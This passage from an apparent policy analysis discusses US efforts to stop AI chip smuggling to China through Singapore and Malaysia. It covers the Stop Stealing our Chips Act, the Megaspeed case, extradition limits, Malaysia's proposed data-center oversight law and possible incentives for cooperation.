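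The act has broad support. A House committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A month later the Senate passed its own bill unanimously, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House then held the Senate bill "at the desk" instead of sending it to a committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it on its own or as part of another law.

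BIS may be able to pay for some tips even without the act. The Senate's draft budget would let BIS spend money on "awards of compensation to informers" under the export-control statute. The act would add fixed percentages and protection from retaliation, which matter to someone deciding whether to risk their job.

### The limits of American reach

US law may still apply to goods after they are shipped abroad, but American investigators need the other government's permission to work there. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes the American check at Megaspeed in June 2025 as voluntary. If a company refuses a check, BIS can restrict its future purchases, but it can't search the building. The Justice Department has to ask Malaysia for help to get bank records or seize servers in Kuala Lumpur.

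Local law may also forbid a company to cooperate. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. If a Chinese-owned data center in Johor keeps its accounts in Shenzhen, the United States could penalize it for withholding records that Chinese law forbids it to hand over, and China could penalize it if it complied.

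Extradition is slow and sometimes impossible. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, but not with Indonesia or China, and Brazil generally doesn't extradite its own citizens. Most treaties also require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Singapore does not enforce unilateral American export controls, so an American request there would probably have a better chance if it were based on fraud charges.

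The Megaspeed case shows how investigators in two countries can fail to help each other. Singapore's police impounded the former chief executive's passport on the day of the American check. They returned it eight months later, having found too little evidence for a charge, and the executive left Singapore that day. None of the six other people under investigation has been in Singapore since the inquiry began in February 2025. The United States had announced no charges, so American prosecutors had no evident basis for asking Singapore to hold anyone.

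Singapore has had trouble getting evidence from the United States as well. After its government complained publicly about the lack of help, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the Megaspeed case in Washington with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau. They agreed to keep talking but announced no next steps, according to Garekar (2026), *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. Each country wants records that the other can obtain more easily, so an agreed deadline for answering requests would be more useful than another general promise to cooperate.

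### What Singapore and Malaysia do themselves

Singapore's fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison for each offense, the same maximum as for a criminal violation of US export controls. For a dealer who lives in Singapore, these charges are probably the more serious threat, because local police can make an arrest without an extradition request. But they cover only deals that involve deception under Singapore law, so a seller that tells its supplier the truth and later resells the servers without a US license may not have committed fraud.

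Malaysia already requires a permit to export AI chips and is considering closer supervision of its data centers. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law could require companies planning data centers to disclose who would run them, where they would be and how many chips they would bring in, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

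Such a law would give Malaysian officials some of the information they have been asking Washington for. As described, though, it would cover planned data centers and imports, so it might miss existing sites and later resales. Malaysia could cover those too by requiring every operator to report its chips once a year and each sale within a few days. Malaysian inspectors could then check the reports on their own authority.

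Malaysia's position on Megaspeed changed quickly. When Johari described the proposed law, he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local unit. If Speedmatrix had bought chips for its own data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". The next day, his ministry said it was working with customs to look into possible re-exports.

On November 24, after BIS had added Speedmatrix and six other companies to the Entity List, Malaysia said it would advise all data-center operators not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This advice goes further than the listing, which restricts the supply of goods under the EAR. According to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), Malaysia also pointed out that PT Megaspeed International, which BIS had listed under Malaysia, is an Indonesian company. Local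 officials could have caught this small mistake before publication.

### Threats and incentives

Washington also hopes to influence other governments directly. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face penalties such as import restrictions and a lower export-control status, and the companies involved could face listing or a temporary export ban.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not define "tolerate" in its summary of the rule. Singapore prosecutes fraud involving servers but does not enforce American controls as such. Malaysia requires permits but has sometimes waited for evidence before investigating. American officials could call either policy tolerance or cooperation, so a government can't tell exactly what it must do to avoid punishment. Bureaucracy Times adds that BIS has not shown how much diversion new licenses would prevent, compared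 with better enforcement of existing rules.

The threat to restrict imports is powerful but imprecise. Carrying it out would hurt Malaysian manufacturers that have never handled an AI chip, and might make Malaysia's government less willing to share information. Acting against individual companies is more precise. Lowering the country's export-control status falls between the two in precision, since it would affect honest chip buyers as well as smugglers.

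Malaysia has a lot to lose from either American penalties or a loss of Chinese customers. It attracted RM123.5 billion in data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that tighter US rules would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centers, and he expected Malaysia to be among the hardest hit.

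Johari has been more positive in public, saying that the rules will give investors "clear direction". But he wants the United States to provide shipping documents before Malaysia accuses anyone of re-exporting chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he told Malaysian media, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. As of November 18, he said, Malaysia had received no evidence that data-center tenants had re-exported chips.

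Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, took a similar position after the Megaspeed listing, saying, "We do not want Singapore to be used and abused as a conduit". His government also wants access to the technology in return for cooperating. Its ministries are exploring ways to give Singapore businesses "trusted access", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

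BIS could offer to waive its license requirement for local resales of older chips in a country that kept its own registry, allowed joint inspections and answered American requests within, say, 30 days. The United States would have to share import records and answer that country's requests just as quickly. The waiver would leave BIS officers with fewer harmless sales to review, and BIS could restore the requirement if the country stopped cooperating.
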